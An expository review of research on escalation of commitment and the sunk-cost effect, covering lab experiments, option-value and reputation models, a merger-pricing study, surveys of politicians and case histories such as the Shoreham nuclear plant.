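The player starts a hand with 150 points and three of the five shared cards showing. A first bet of 50 points reveals the fourth card. The player can then quit with 100 points or bet those 100 on the last card, ending with 300 points after a win and none after a loss. Ignoring rare ties, betting again is worth 300 × (1 − *p*) points on average, where *p* is the chance of losing. The forward-looking rule is therefore to bet again if *p* is below two-thirds and quit if it is above.

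Players made the first bet themselves in a third of the hands and left it to one of two computer advisers in the rest. They knew that "Random" bet half the time, whatever the cards, and that "Maximize" bet only when the odds were favorable. Doerflinger and colleagues had measured the 49 players' preferences before the game by asking them whether they would bet on each of the 150 hands.

The third experiment, with 80 people online, also varied the wording. Half of the players started from zero and gained points, while the other half started with 27,000 points and lost some, but the final payments were identical. The table gives the main estimates as odds ratios, adjusted for the chance of losing. An odds ratio of 3 would raise a 50 percent chance of betting again to 75 percent.

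| Comparison | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own first bet, compared with Random's | 5.87 | 2.69 |
| Maximize's first bet, compared with Random's | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Hand the player had wanted to bet on beforehand, compared with other hands | 3.46 | 2.10 |
| Outcomes worded as losses, compared with gains | not tested | 1.72 |

Preference clearly mattered, but players were also more likely to continue after their own first bet than after Maximize's, even though they knew that Maximize followed the odds. So they can't all have continued because they thought a good judge had made the first bet.

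The measure of preference has a weakness, though. If a player rejected a hand beforehand and Random bet on it, the player might still dislike it at the second decision, but if the player bet on it, they must have changed their mind. The earlier yes-or-no answer doesn't capture this change, so some of the apparent effect of responsibility may still be an effect of preference. A similar selection problem affects the experiments in which mice, rats and people waited.

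Wording the outcomes as losses made players more willing to bet, as one would expect from the shape of the value function, although the evidence is modest (p = .039). Doerflinger and colleagues had expected responsibility to matter more under this wording, but if anything it mattered less, because players bet more on hands that an adviser had started. People can apparently feel they are losing on a project that somebody else began, which is one reason to doubt that replacing the decision-maker would always be enough to stop escalation.

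The players bet too often on hands they should have dropped and too seldom on hands with a good chance of winning. Having made the first bet made them more likely to stay in with either kind of hand, so they kept betting on more bad hands but quit fewer good ones too early. Similarly, Dhanda and colleagues found that people favored their own division whether it was doing well or badly.

A paid experiment by Negrini and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect of responsibility. Doerflinger and colleagues suggest that this is because participants did not know the cost or the chance of success when they first invested, so they could not judge whether they were choosing well. That is plausible, but nobody has yet varied this uncertainty to see whether the effect of responsibility disappears.

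### Repeated bad news

Staw and Fox (1977) asked participants to make three further investments after the failure began. According to Jackson and colleagues, people invested heavily at first, much less the second time, and significantly more again the third. The evidence for self-justification is that people who had made the original decision invested more than people who had not, but this difference disappeared after the first of the three investments. Jackson and colleagues also describe an experiment with ten decisions, in which people escalated just after the failure and then cut back.

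Jackson and colleagues' own study of the failing radar project shows a steadier decline. At the first decision, students could invest between $5 million and $10 million and chose $6.3 million. By the fifth, those still investing authorized an average of $1.06 million, when the minimum was $1 million. In answers collected after each decision, students reported more anger and less confidence that they had decided well as the bad news continued.

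Anger after one decision did not predict what students did at the next, but confidence did. Each extra point on the seven-point confidence scale went with roughly 30 percent higher odds of continuing, though the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be close to zero. Confidence had no detectable link with how much money students invested next. A more serious limitation is that every student had made the first investment, so the study can't show whether people who start a project give up on it more slowly than people who inherit it.

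Self-justification is hard to test with results like these. Each new failure might revive the need to prove the first decision right, which would lead people to keep investing. Jackson and colleagues recognize this, but they expected people to invest less because excuses become harder to find as failures accumulate. If the theory allows for both, neither a rise nor a fall in investment is strong evidence for or against it. A better test is to compare people who made the first decision with people who inherited it, and in Staw and Fox's experiment the difference between them was short-lived.

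There is reasonable evidence that people favor decisions they made themselves, although the effect did not appear in the Polish study, the bus experiment or the work by Negrini and colleagues, and preference may explain much of it. Whether failure makes people put more into their own decisions is in serious doubt, because participants in both replications of Staw's experiment gave less to a failing choice. An executive who started a failing program will probably cut it less than a newcomer would, but there is little reason to expect bad results alone to make the executive spend more.

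## When persisting is rational or serves the decision-maker

When an executive keeps a failing program alive longer than a newcomer would, the decision may be right for the company, or it may be right for the executive and wrong for everyone else. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people often have rational grounds for letting past spending affect their choices: the information that spending carries, concern for reputation, and limits on money and time.

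Suppose a firm with a fixed budget of $10 million has spent $8 million on a mediocre product and needs $2 million to finish it. A better product would cost $5 million from scratch, which the firm no longer has, so finishing the mediocre one may be the best option it can still afford. Past spending can also provide information. *Mnemonomics* describes an investor who has forgotten how promising a project looked at the start. The amount he put in is a clue to what he thought of it then. The forward-looking rule still holds in both cases.

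### Keeping a choice open

Option value is a more common reason to continue. O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, apply it to firms deciding whether to leave an industry. A firm that leaves must pay again to return, so if conditions might improve, it can make sense to accept some losses for a while and wait.

Suppose a factory will lose $10 million over the next year, after which its owner will know whether demand has recovered. Demand has a 30 percent chance of recovering, in which case the factory would then earn $100 million. If demand stays low, running the factory beyond that year would lose another $80 million. Closing it costs nothing and brings in nothing, but reopening it would be expensive. The table gives the average result of each plan in present values, for two possible costs of reopening.

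| Plan, with results in $ million | Reopening costs 60 | Reopening costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Close for good | 0 | 0 |
| Stay open for good | −36 | −36 |
| Stay open for a year, then decide | +20 | +20 |
| Close now, reopen if demand recovers | +12 | +24 |

An owner who treated the decision as now or never would compare −36 with 0 and close. Staying open for a year and then deciding is much better than either. Waiting costs $10 million and avoids a 30 percent chance of having to pay to reopen. If reopening costs $60 million, avoiding that chance is worth $18 million, so the owner should wait. If reopening costs $20 million, avoiding it is worth only $6 million, so the owner should close at once. O'Brien and Folta make the general point that the value of staying can't exceed the cost of getting back in.

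They also call it "entirely rational" to pay attention to sunk costs when deciding whether to leave. That is too strong, because the cost of reopening is a future expense and past spending is at best a guide to its size. If the owner paid $200 million for equipment that now sells for $20 million, the owner should use the lower figure to estimate the cost of reopening.

The argument also assumes that the firm will leave if things don't improve. The option is worth less to an owner who might keep the factory running after bad news. If reopening costs $60 million, closing now is the better plan once the chance of the owner doing that exceeds one in seven. The option-value argument is therefore weakest for people who are prone to escalation.

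Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory predicts. O'Brien and Folta cite a study by Moel and Tufano, in which a model with option value explained the opening and closing of North American gold mines better than one without it. Another study, of firms that stopped exporting, had mixed results. O'Brien and Folta's own data cover 167,795 yearly records of firms' business segments from 1985 to 2003, including 4,038 exits from an industry. They measured uncertainty by the volatility of share prices. Sunk costs are hard to observe, so they used heavy research spending as a sign of them, because firms can seldom resell what research produces. They found that uncertainty made firms less likely to leave an industry, but only where the sunk costs of entering and leaving were sizeable.

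Option value would explain that pattern, but so could bias, since an executive who hates to write off a large investment would also find it easier to stay hopeful in an unpredictable market.

By contrast, Intel left the memory chip market in 1985, although it had built its success there and the market's future was very uncertain, both of which might have been reasons to wait. O'Brien and Folta argue that leaving cost Intel little because it could move much of its manufacturing and research capability to microprocessors. Intel later became a leading maker of another type of memory.

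### When delay can do permanent harm

Option value can also be a reason to stop. Pindyck points out in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* that when a firm invests, it gives up the option of waiting for news about the likely returns. A manager who puts more money into a doubtful project keeps the project going but loses the chance to hold that money until more is known. Whether continuing or stopping leaves more options open depends on which is harder to undo.

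Suppose engineers at a profitable plant suspect a dangerous fault and need three months to find out whether it exists. There is a 20 percent chance that it does. If so, running the plant during those months carries a 10 percent chance of an explosion that does $2 billion of harm. The plant would earn $15 million in that time, which is a legitimate reason to keep it running, as revenue would be for an AI company. The average result of running it is:

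> 15 − (0.2 × 0.1 × 2,000) = −$25 million

The owner could instead close the plant for three months and, if there is no fault, pay $10 million to restart it. The chance of no fault is 80 percent, so closing costs $8 million on average. Closing is better by $17 million, even though the plant is probably safe. The engineers get their answer under either plan, but only closing guarantees that the owner can still act on it.

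On these figures, keeping the plant running would be better if restarting cost more than about $31 million. Someone who wants to delay a shutdown until more is known therefore has to compare the cost of restarting with the harm that could happen in the meantime, rather than just point out that the danger is uncertain.

### A leader with nothing more to lose

Everyone in a company or country could accept option value as a reason to continue. A leader's wish to stay in power is different, because the leader benefits and other people may be harmed. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) studies this conflict of interest in foreign interventions, where a head of state is likely to know much more than the public.

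*Gambling for resurrection* means taking a bad gamble because it offers the only chance of staying in power. Imagine a president whose war is going badly. If she withdraws, the country loses $10 billion and voters are certain to remove her. If she fights on, she has a 20 percent chance of a success that saves her job and costs the country nothing more, and an 80 percent chance of a defeat that costs the country $30 billion, after which voters still remove her.

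Fighting on costs the country $24 billion on average, $14 billion more than withdrawing, but it raises the president's chance of staying in office from zero to 20 percent. She would lose office if she withdrew, so a costlier defeat does no further harm to her career. Even if she gives the country's losses one-hundredth of the weight she gives her own, she will fight on as long as staying in office is worth more than $700 million to her.

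The president's choice resembles that of the investor in the prospect theory example, who gambled because of how gains and losses felt to her. But the president would gamble even if she valued every dollar equally, because her personal loss is limited. Owners of a nearly bankrupt company can be in the same position, since their creditors bear much of any further loss.

In this example, the president gambles because she faces removal if she withdraws. If she cared only about keeping her job, she would withdraw if voters would then give her a 25 percent chance of staying in office. A successor whom nobody blamed for the war would also have no need to gamble. The money already spent on the war would affect the president's choice only if it made voters more determined to remove her.

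### Hiding that one noticed too late

A leader whose job is safe for now may still fear for her reputation. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* models a manager who must choose between two projects without always knowing which one suits the conditions. Talent in this model means being more likely to see the right project at the start. A manager who doesn't see it has to guess and learns the truth later, when switching costs something but is still worth it. Future employers can see whether he switched and how the project turned out, but they don't know what he knew or when.

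This simplified version uses invented numbers and assumes that employers ignore how the project turned out. It starts with 100 talented managers and 100 untalented ones. At first, 20 of the talented managers and 60 of the untalented ones fail to see which project is right, so they guess, and half of those guessing in each group get it wrong. If everyone who guessed wrong switches, 10 of the 40 managers who switch are talented (25 percent), compared with 90 of the 160 who stay with their first project (56 percent).

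Switching therefore makes a manager look less talented, even though it is the right decision. If employers will pay $2 million more for a talented manager than for an untalented one, a manager who switches gives up about $625,000 in expected pay. He will switch only if correcting the mistake earns him more than that.

The penalty would shrink if managers usually hid their mistakes, because staying with a project would then be a weaker sign of talent. If nobody switched, employers would see a 50 percent chance that a manager was talented, and switching would cost a manager $500,000. So in this example managers always switch when it gains them more than $625,000, never when it gains them less than $500,000, and some of the time in between. The original model has the same three outcomes. Its manager owns the first business and so pays for the error himself, but he may still continue with the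 wrong project.

A manager has little reason to hide a mistake if his reputation is so settled that changing course would hardly affect it, or if talent makes little difference to pay. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which unequal information played a key role in when escalation occurred. *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) suggests that a chief executive may also hope to leave before the result is public.

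In an extension of the model, a project has many stages, and the later a manager discovers a mistake, the less talented he seems. He might then switch early, when the company has spent little, but refuse to switch late, when it has spent a lot. Someone studying company records would see persistence rise with past spending and might mistake this for the sunk-cost effect, when the manager was worried only about how late he seemed to have noticed the problem.

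This explanation doesn't work for a project whose failure is already obvious to everyone, because there is nothing left to hide. It also doesn't explain why students choose to finish a plane in a hypothetical scenario when no employer will see their answers.

### Audiences that reward persistence

Observers with the same information as a leader may still prefer that the leader continue. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested this in three experiments in *Staying the Course*. They recruited 3,888 people and kept 2,620 after excluding those who failed comprehension questions. These exclusions removed 43 percent of participants in the third experiment.

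In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive who had completed 90 percent of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product, and others read that the executive abandoned it to cut losses. Participants rated the executive who finished higher for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference for ability was smaller and not quite significant. Participants also rated the executive who finished as funnier, and the effects on integrity and benevolence were not significantly larger than the effect on humor, so some of the extra trust may just reflect a generally better impression.

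In the second experiment, observers received a small bonus and could send any part of it to a player who had supposedly made the executive's decision. The experimenters would triple the amount sent, and the player would decide how much to return. Observers sent 60 percent of their bonus to a player who had finished the product and 47 percent to one who had stopped, which Dorison and colleagues report as a relative increase of 29 percent.

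In the third experiment, participants made the executive's decision themselves. Those who chose to finish the product said they would return 35 percent of whatever they received, compared with 31 percent among those who stopped. The difference is small, and participants chose which group they were in, so it doesn't show that persisting makes anyone more trustworthy.

Telling participants that an observer would see their decision did not make them more likely to finish. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' standards so thoroughly that they follow them even in private. That may be true, but the result doesn't directly support the idea that people persist to impress others, and the evidence for that idea is weaker than the evidence that audiences reward persistence.

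Every executive in these experiments had already spent money, so observers might simply have liked people who invest. *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making* (Umphres, 2020) describes four experiments and a replication, with 2,754 participants in total, that included a comparison case with no past spending. The first three experiments were about the plane, a boring film in a hotel room and a governor's infrastructure project. The table shows how competent the decision-maker seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

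| Scenario | Money spent, continues | Money spent, stops | Nothing spent, goes ahead | Nothing spent, declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 | 3.98 |
| Hotel film | 3.30 | 3.07 | 3.19 | 3.45 |
| Infrastructure | 3.62 | 3.11 | 3.08 | 3.96 |

Observers preferred the person who went ahead if there had been past spending, and the person who declined if there had not. People's willingness to vote for the governor followed the same pattern.

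Umphres's assumption that the prospects are identical with and without past spending is doubtful in the plane and governor scenarios. As in the original airline story, the same payment buys much more when a project is nearly finished. The governor's last $4 billion completes a $40 billion project, and observers may have thought finishing was sensible for that reason. The film scenario is a fairer comparison because the rest of the film is equally boring whether the guest paid $19.95 or nothing. Past spending changed the competence ratings in the film scenario about half as much as in the plane scenario and about a third as much as in the governor scenario.

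In the fourth experiment, 925 people judged a version of the plane decision and divided 20 cents between themselves and the decision-maker. When money had already been spent, they gave 34 percent to someone who continued and 27 percent to someone who stopped. When none had been spent, they gave 25 percent to someone who invested and 36 percent to someone who declined. A replication of the past-spending condition with 622 people had a similar result, 35 percent against 29 percent. The decision-maker had taken over after the first investment, so even a newcomer earned more by continuing.

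Teaching observers about sunk costs may not change this, since people in the same experiment who said they had learned about them were no less likely to prefer continuing. But the sums were tiny, and the observers did not bear the consequences. Voters or a board might think less of persistence after several years of losses, and neither set of experiments followed anyone for that long.

### Telling the reasons apart

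When companies persist more after spending more, as Guenzel found with acquired businesses, researchers have to consider whether something else changed along with the spending. A larger project may cost more to restart, and its manager may have more to hide. Changes of leadership are also hard to interpret. A new leader who stops a project sooner may have no need for self-justification, but may also have no job or reputation to save, or the board may have hired them to close it. The best evidence for the sunk-cost effect would be persistence that grew with past spending even when restarting was cheap, the bad news was public, the leader's job was safe and the audience would have approved of stopping.

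| Reason to continue | If past spending is higher and the future is the same | If a leader whom nobody blames takes over | What would favor stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option value | No change | No change | Cheap restarting, or a risk of permanent harm from delay |
| Gambling for resurrection | No change, unless removal becomes more likely | Stops sooner | A good chance of keeping the job after stopping |
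| Hiding a late discovery | No change, unless the discovery looks later | Stops sooner | Bad news that everyone already has |
| Pleasing an audience | Persists more, if the audience cares about the spending | Little change | An audience that approves of stopping |
| Sunk-cost effect | Persists more | May stop somewhat sooner | A use for what the money bought, so that less seems wasted |

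## Evidence from executives, politicians and large projects

Professional basketball teams face a version of the airline president's problem. A team that uses an early pick in the yearly draft on one player gives up the chance to take somebody else, and then has to decide game by game whether to keep playing him. Staw and Hoang (1995) and Camerer and Weber (1999) found that teams in the National Basketball Association escalated their commitment to high draft picks. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, repeats Eyster's 2002 objection that the teams may simply have still believed these players were good. A team picks a player early because it expects him to be good, and if it learns about players slowly, it will go on expecting that for a while after he disappoints.

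It is hard to isolate the sunk-cost effect in most company records. Executives pay more for businesses they think highly of, and that opinion, rather than the price, may be why they keep the expensive ones longer. To separate the two, a researcher needs a price that changed after the buyer committed to the purchase, for reasons unrelated to the buyer's opinion of the business.

### Mergers whose price changed after signing

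Guenzel found such prices in mergers. Listed companies often buy other companies with their own shares, and many of these contracts fix the number of shares. Suppose a buyer agrees to hand over 2 million shares when they trade at $50, which makes the price $100 million. The deal takes about three months to complete. If a rising stock market lifts the buyer's shares to $55 in the meantime, the buyer ends up paying $110 million for the same business, although no executive decided that it was worth the extra $10 million.

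The buyer's shares could also rise because investors learn that the merger is a good one, and then the higher price would go with a better business. Guenzel therefore ignored the buyer's own share price and used only the movement of the whole market, less the rise that investors would normally expect, adjusted for how strongly the buyer's industry tends to follow the market. He calculated the change in cost like this:

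> Change in cost = unexpected market return × fraction of the price paid in shares × (deal value ÷ buyer's market value)

For example, if the unexpected return is 10 percent, 80 percent of the price is paid in shares, and the deal is worth 16 percent of the buyer's market value, then the change in cost is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.16, or 1.28 percent of the buyer's market value. That is the *interquartile range* of cost changes in Guenzel's data, meaning the difference between the change a quarter of the way up the ranked list and the change three-quarters of the way up.

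Guenzel took several thousand acquisitions that listed US companies made between 1980 and 2016, and searched databases and news archives for those the buyer later sold off completely. He found 279 that had been bought for a fixed number of shares, and matched each with a similar acquisition that the buyer had not sold. The median purchase cost $99 million. Buyers that sold did so an average of 4.7 years after the purchase. He compared purchases from the same year, so a general boom or slump that year can't explain the result.

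An interquartile rise in the cost of an acquisition led companies to sell the acquired business at a rate 8 to 9 percent lower. In the simplest version of the analysis, the coefficient is −0.065 per percentage point of extra cost, so an interquartile rise of 1.28 points multiplies the rate of sale by *e* to the power −0.065 × 1.28, or 0.92. If companies would otherwise sell 100 of every 1,000 such businesses in a given year, they would sell about 92 after the rise. Companies sold about 5 percent more often when their own shares had done 10 percentage points worse over the previous year. They sold nearly 50 percent more often when the acquired business was in an industry in financial distress, a much larger difference than the one for cost.

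The buyer in the example gave up the same 2 million shares either way, and a rising market probably made the acquired business more valuable too, so the price change should be irrelevant to a later decision to sell. The result depends on executives thinking of the price in dollars. Guenzel notes that merger agreements typically list changes in the share price as a main risk, and that newspapers report how such changes affect a deal's value.

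### Checking for other explanations

A rising market might affect later sales in some other way, such as by improving business conditions for the buyer. Guenzel tested this with market movements that could not have changed the price. He first repeated the analysis using movements in the three months right after completion, when the buyer had already paid. The estimated link with later sales was close to zero and had the opposite sign. He also looked at 91 businesses bought under contracts that fixed the price in dollars and let the number of shares vary. Market movements before completion didn't predict sales of these businesses either. A sample of 91 could easily miss a moderate effect, so the first placebo test is stronger evidence.

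Cancelled mergers could also bias the estimate. If the market rises after signing, buyers with little faith in the merger might cancel, while enthusiasts complete it and later keep what they bought. Past cost would then seem to matter when it did not. But companies cancel only about 10 percent of mergers paid for in shares, often because of a regulator or court, and rarely after the market has risen. When Guenzel dropped the fifth of deals most likely to fall through, the estimate hardly changed.

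Guenzel acknowledges that the placebo tests can't rule out other effects of a higher price, such as a change in how much the buyer invests in the business afterward. The estimate changed little when he adjusted for the buyer's debt, performance and access to money. Because the buyer pays in shares, a higher price doesn't leave it with less cash, so it doesn't face the tighter budget that McAfee and colleagues offered as a rational reason for persisting.

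Of the reasons to continue compared in the previous section, the sunk-cost effect and the wish to please an audience that cares about past spending both fit this result well. A market rise doesn't make it harder to buy a similar business later or make a chief executive look slower to notice a mistake, so those reasons fit less well. Guenzel reaches much the same conclusion, that chief executives either dislike giving up something that cost a lot or expect board members to think that way and act to protect their careers.

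### Which companies hold on longest

The estimates for different groups help a little in choosing between these two. The table shows how much an interquartile rise in cost reduced the rate of sale. The comparisons involving chief executives use only businesses that the buyer eventually sold.

| Group | Reduction in the rate of sale |
|---|---|
| Buyer with easy access to money | 13% |
| Buyer short of money | 6% |
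| Chief executive who made the purchase still in office | 13% |
| After that chief executive has left | 7% |
| Original chief executive, smaller company | 13.2% |
| Original chief executive, larger company | 9.8% |

Companies that were short of money were less influenced by what they had paid, presumably because they needed to sell whatever they could.

The effect was 30 to 50 percent weaker once the chief executive who had made the purchase was gone. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of old and new leaders, such as Weisbach's 1995 finding that companies are more likely to sell an acquired business after the responsible chief executive has left. Guenzel tested the narrower question of whether an accidental rise in the price matters more to the person who was in charge when it happened. It seems to, which fits the experiments in which people favored their own choices. But the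 estimate for successors is imprecise. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than estimated. If the 7 percent estimate is right, roughly half of the effect remains after a change of leader.

Young chief executives have the most to lose from a damaged reputation, but the effect was no stronger among them. Guenzel takes this as a sign that career worries are not the main cause. Age is a crude measure of such worries, since someone close to retirement may care a lot about how people will remember a famous acquisition. Guenzel also suggests that chief executives of larger companies are more sophisticated decision-makers, and points out that they were more likely to have attended a top university. But the groups are small, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways, including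 how closely others watch the chief executive.

Holding on to a business for longer is harmful only if the company should have sold it sooner. Guenzel could not check this directly because he had no records of what each business was earning. Instead, he estimated when companies would have sold if the price had not gone up. The average delay was 87 days and the median was 38. During the delay, the buyer's shares did 3.9 percent worse than those of other companies in its industry. The delay might have caused this, or the poor performance might have finally pushed the company to sell, so Guenzel calls the evidence suggestive.

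His design is precise because it uses small changes in cost. An extra cost of 1.28 percent of a company's market value is minor, and it would be wrong to scale the result up to predict what a company would do after spending a large part of its value on one project. Selling a business is also easier than closing one, because the buildings stay in use, somebody pays for them, and the chief executive can say the business has gone to a better owner. Both points suggest that the effect could be larger where more money is at stake and there is no buyer, but nobody has measured it as carefully in such cases.

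Guenzel offers weaker evidence from venture capital, where investors fund young companies in several rounds. Investors who already hold a stake tend to invest again in the next round, especially in companies that eventually fail. One investor told the researcher Guler that "the more money that goes in, we are less likely to walk away". But these investors chose the companies themselves, so the basketball objection applies to them in full.

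### Politicians and a disappointing loan program

A chief executive who clings to an acquisition answers mostly to owners who want to make money, while politicians answer to voters and spend other people's money. This might make politicians more careful or less careful. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues put the same question to 382 serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to 4,415 citizens of those countries. Two of the researchers wrote in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that the politicians answered on tablets and laptops during face-to-face interviews. The citizens took part online.

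The question concerned a government program that had lent $500 million to small businesses, with full repayment expected. After five years, $50 million was missing in one version and $200 million in the other. The department in charge wanted another $100 million to extend the program for a year and help businesses that were struggling to repay. Its officials projected that this would recover all the missing money and the new $100 million. In half of the interviews, the scenario also included an election a month away and reporters asking how the politician would vote. The figures by country come from Sheffer and colleagues' *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

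| Voted to extend the program | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 84% | 71% |
| Belgium | 85% | 69% |
| Canada | 75% | 60% |
| Israel | 90% | 84% |
| $50 million missing | 86% | 72% |
| $200 million missing | 81% | 70% |
| No mention of an election | 86% | 72% |
| Election in a month | 81% | 70% |

(The journal originally printed the wrong chart for this experiment. The last four rows agree with what the corrected chart shows.)

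Politicians were clearly more willing than citizens to extend the program, except perhaps in Israel, where only 53 politicians took part. The political makeup of the sample isn't the main reason for this difference. Conservatives were badly underrepresented among the Canadian members of parliament, but the Belgian sample closely matched the real balance of parties and showed the same gap of about 15 points.

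It is less clear that sunk costs contribute to the gap at all. If the officials' projections are right, the new $100 million would recover $150 million when the shortfall is small and $300 million when it is large. Extending the program would then be a good investment in both cases, and someone who ignored the past would vote for it. In the terms used earlier, the missing loans are spent but recoverable.

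Whether to extend therefore depends on how much a voter trusts the officials. Suppose a voter thinks the officials are either exactly right or will get nothing back. The extension is then worthwhile if the chance that they are right is above 67 percent with $50 million missing, or above 33 percent with $200 million missing. So both the forward-looking rule and the sunk-cost effect predict more support after the larger loss. Neither politicians nor citizens showed this pattern. Support was slightly lower after the larger loss, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The larger shortfall may have made people trust the officials less, because their last projection had been so far off, and this could have canceled any sunk-cost effect.

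Everyone in the experiment read about a program that had lost money, so there was no comparison group without sunk costs. The safest reading is that politicians are more inclined than citizens to give a disappointing program another chance when its managers promise a recovery. That is escalation of commitment in the broad sense, and it could matter a good deal when a government has to judge a company's assurances. But the difference might come from politicians' trust in officials, whom they deal with all the time.

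Public accountability had little effect. Mentioning the election and the reporters lowered support by about 5 points among politicians, which could be chance, and by about 2 points among citizens, which was barely statistically significant. The politicians did not become keener to persist when they expected public scrutiny, although Dorison and colleagues found that observers may reward people who persist.

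In a separate experiment in the same interviews, Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians stuck more than citizens did to whichever policy the question presented as the *status quo*, the policy already in place. This preference can look just like the sunk-cost effect, since most programs that have absorbed a lot of money are also up and running, but it doesn't require any past spending. A politician with a strong preference for the status quo would hesitate to close a program that had cost nothing, and would also hesitate to start a worthwhile new one.

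The politicians were just as sensitive as citizens to whether a choice sounded like a gain or a loss. In an earlier round, 154 of them answered a well-known question that asks people to choose between two programs for a disease outbreak, one with a certain result and one that is a gamble with the same average result. When the results were described as lives saved, 41 percent of politicians chose the gamble, compared with 80 percent when they were described as deaths. Among citizens the figures were 36 and 71 percent. Prospect theory predicts this pattern, and it suggests that experience in office doesn't stop people from being drawn to a gamble that might avoid a certain loss.

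### Officials and officers playing for money

The politicians faced no consequences for choosing badly, but Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, gave experienced leaders a task with real, though small, stakes. He recruited 77 people from a course for senior executives at the Harvard Kennedy School, most of them high-ranking civil servants and military officers, and 64 adults from the Boston area with similar backgrounds but less authority at work.

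Each player began with half of an island and $10 in the form of 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each. On each turn, players could stop and keep the money for their remaining soldiers, or send up to 15 soldiers to capture more land. Anyone who captured the whole island would win $200. Renshon set up the game so that players ended every turn with less land than they started it with, whatever they did, and nobody won the prize. He measured escalation by how much they spent before giving up.

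Before the game, some players wrote about how they might lose status among their colleagues. Others wrote about gaining status or about an ordinary day. Renshon expected the fear of losing status to make people spend more. Those who wrote about losing status did spend more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Renshon then took account of how much power the players had in their own jobs. Among those who had written about losing status, people with little power spent more than average and people with a lot of power spent less. Power made no detectable difference among those who had written about an ordinary day. In his summary, Renshon claims "strong evidence" that the fear of losing status increases escalation. This overstates the result, because the overall effect was not significant. He also says that earlier research did not clearly predict how power would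 affect spending. The finding appeared with several measures of power, but these overlap heavily, so it still needs to be replicated with new players.

Like the loan question, the game is limited as evidence about sunk costs because nobody entered it partway through with nothing already lost. Playing on for a while was also not foolish. A player who risked the full $10 for a prize of $200 needed only a 5 percent chance of winning to break even, and couldn't know at first that the real chance was far lower. But when their status was not threatened, senior officials and officers gave up a losing campaign about as slowly as other people did, which doesn't support the idea that leaders are trained to cut their losses.

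### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Experiments last minutes, whereas the decisions people remember as disasters of escalation took years and involved whole organizations. The Long Island Lighting Company, or LILCO, started planning a nuclear power plant in 1965, according to a court opinion by Goettel, a federal judge who heard one of the many disputes about the plant. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, report that the expected cost was $75 million when LILCO announced the project in 1966. Over the next 23 years it rose to more than $5 billion, an increase of about 20 percent a year, while American consumer prices rose less than fourfold. LILCO finished the plant, at Shoreham on Long Island, and then gave it up under an agreement with New York State. The plant never went into commercial operation.

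A 67-fold increase in cost doesn't prove that LILCO was wrong to continue at any particular moment. For example, an owner might be building a plant that will be worth $2 billion when it runs. The builders say they need $1 billion to finish it. When that is spent, they ask for another $1 billion, and the same thing happens twice more. At each review, the owner compares $1 billion of remaining cost with $2 billion of benefit and correctly decides to go on, given those estimates. The owner ends up paying $4 billion for a plant worth half as much, without ever treating past spending as a reason to continue. The mistake is to keep believing the estimates when, by the third request, the owner should have expected a fourth.

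Ross and Staw found support for a model in which the forces that sustain such a project change over time. The project begins because the economics look good. When the news turns bad, the people in charge persist for psychological and social reasons, such as the need to justify themselves and save face. Later the project becomes so much a part of the organization and its politics that it no longer depends on what any one manager thinks. Replacing a manager might therefore stop a project in the middle period but not in the last. This sequence is hard to test with Shoreham alone, because the forces there overlapped and researchers chose the case for its extreme escalation.

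While LILCO was building, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led the federal government to require better emergency plans around reactors. In 1983 Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, concluded that no plan could safely evacuate that part of Long Island, and the state agreed. The backup diesel generators also failed. In *Licensed to kill?*, Aron (1997) traces the dispute between local, state and federal governments over the emergency plan, which ended with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing a plant that its owner had already agreed to cancel.

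By the mid-1980s, almost all the construction money had been spent and the plant was nearly ready, the situation the nuclear executive quoted by Arkes and Blumer had hoped to create. The forward-looking rule then favored opening the plant if it was safe enough. The case for stopping had to be based on the danger to people who could not get away.

LILCO also had a reason to hold out that didn't involve any bias. American utilities normally earn back the cost of a plant by charging their customers for it once it is in service. Suppose, with invented figures, that regulators would let a company collect $4 billion for a plant that ran and $1 billion for one that it abandoned. The construction cost is sunk for the country either way, but stopping would lose the company $3 billion of future income. The company would therefore fight to open the plant even if its managers knew nothing of the earlier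 spending.

The settlement dealt with this problem. A former state senate aide recalls in South Shore Press' *Cautionary Tale of Long Island’s Last Big Power Project* that Governor Mario Cuomo promised LILCO's shareholders that they would be made whole. The state also created a public body, the Long Island Power Authority, to close the plant. So LILCO stopped because the state and the county had blocked the project and other people had agreed to pay for abandoning it, not because somebody persuaded its managers to ignore sunk costs. The aide complains that the whole state was now paying costs that would otherwise have fallen on local customers.

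### Germany's reactors in March 2011

Germany shut down reactors within days of the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, which began on March 11, 2011. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. On March 14 Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and the next day she and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants announced that the seven oldest reactors would go offline. An eighth was already out of service. None of the eight restarted, and that summer parliament voted to close the other nine in stages.

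These reactors had cost a great deal to build, and most could have earned money for years. But their circumstances were very different from Shoreham's. The oldest had been selling electricity for about three decades, so their owners had already earned back much of what they had spent. In terms of mental accounting, closing them did not mean closing an account at a large loss. The owner of a reactor that has never produced anything has no earnings to set against its cost.

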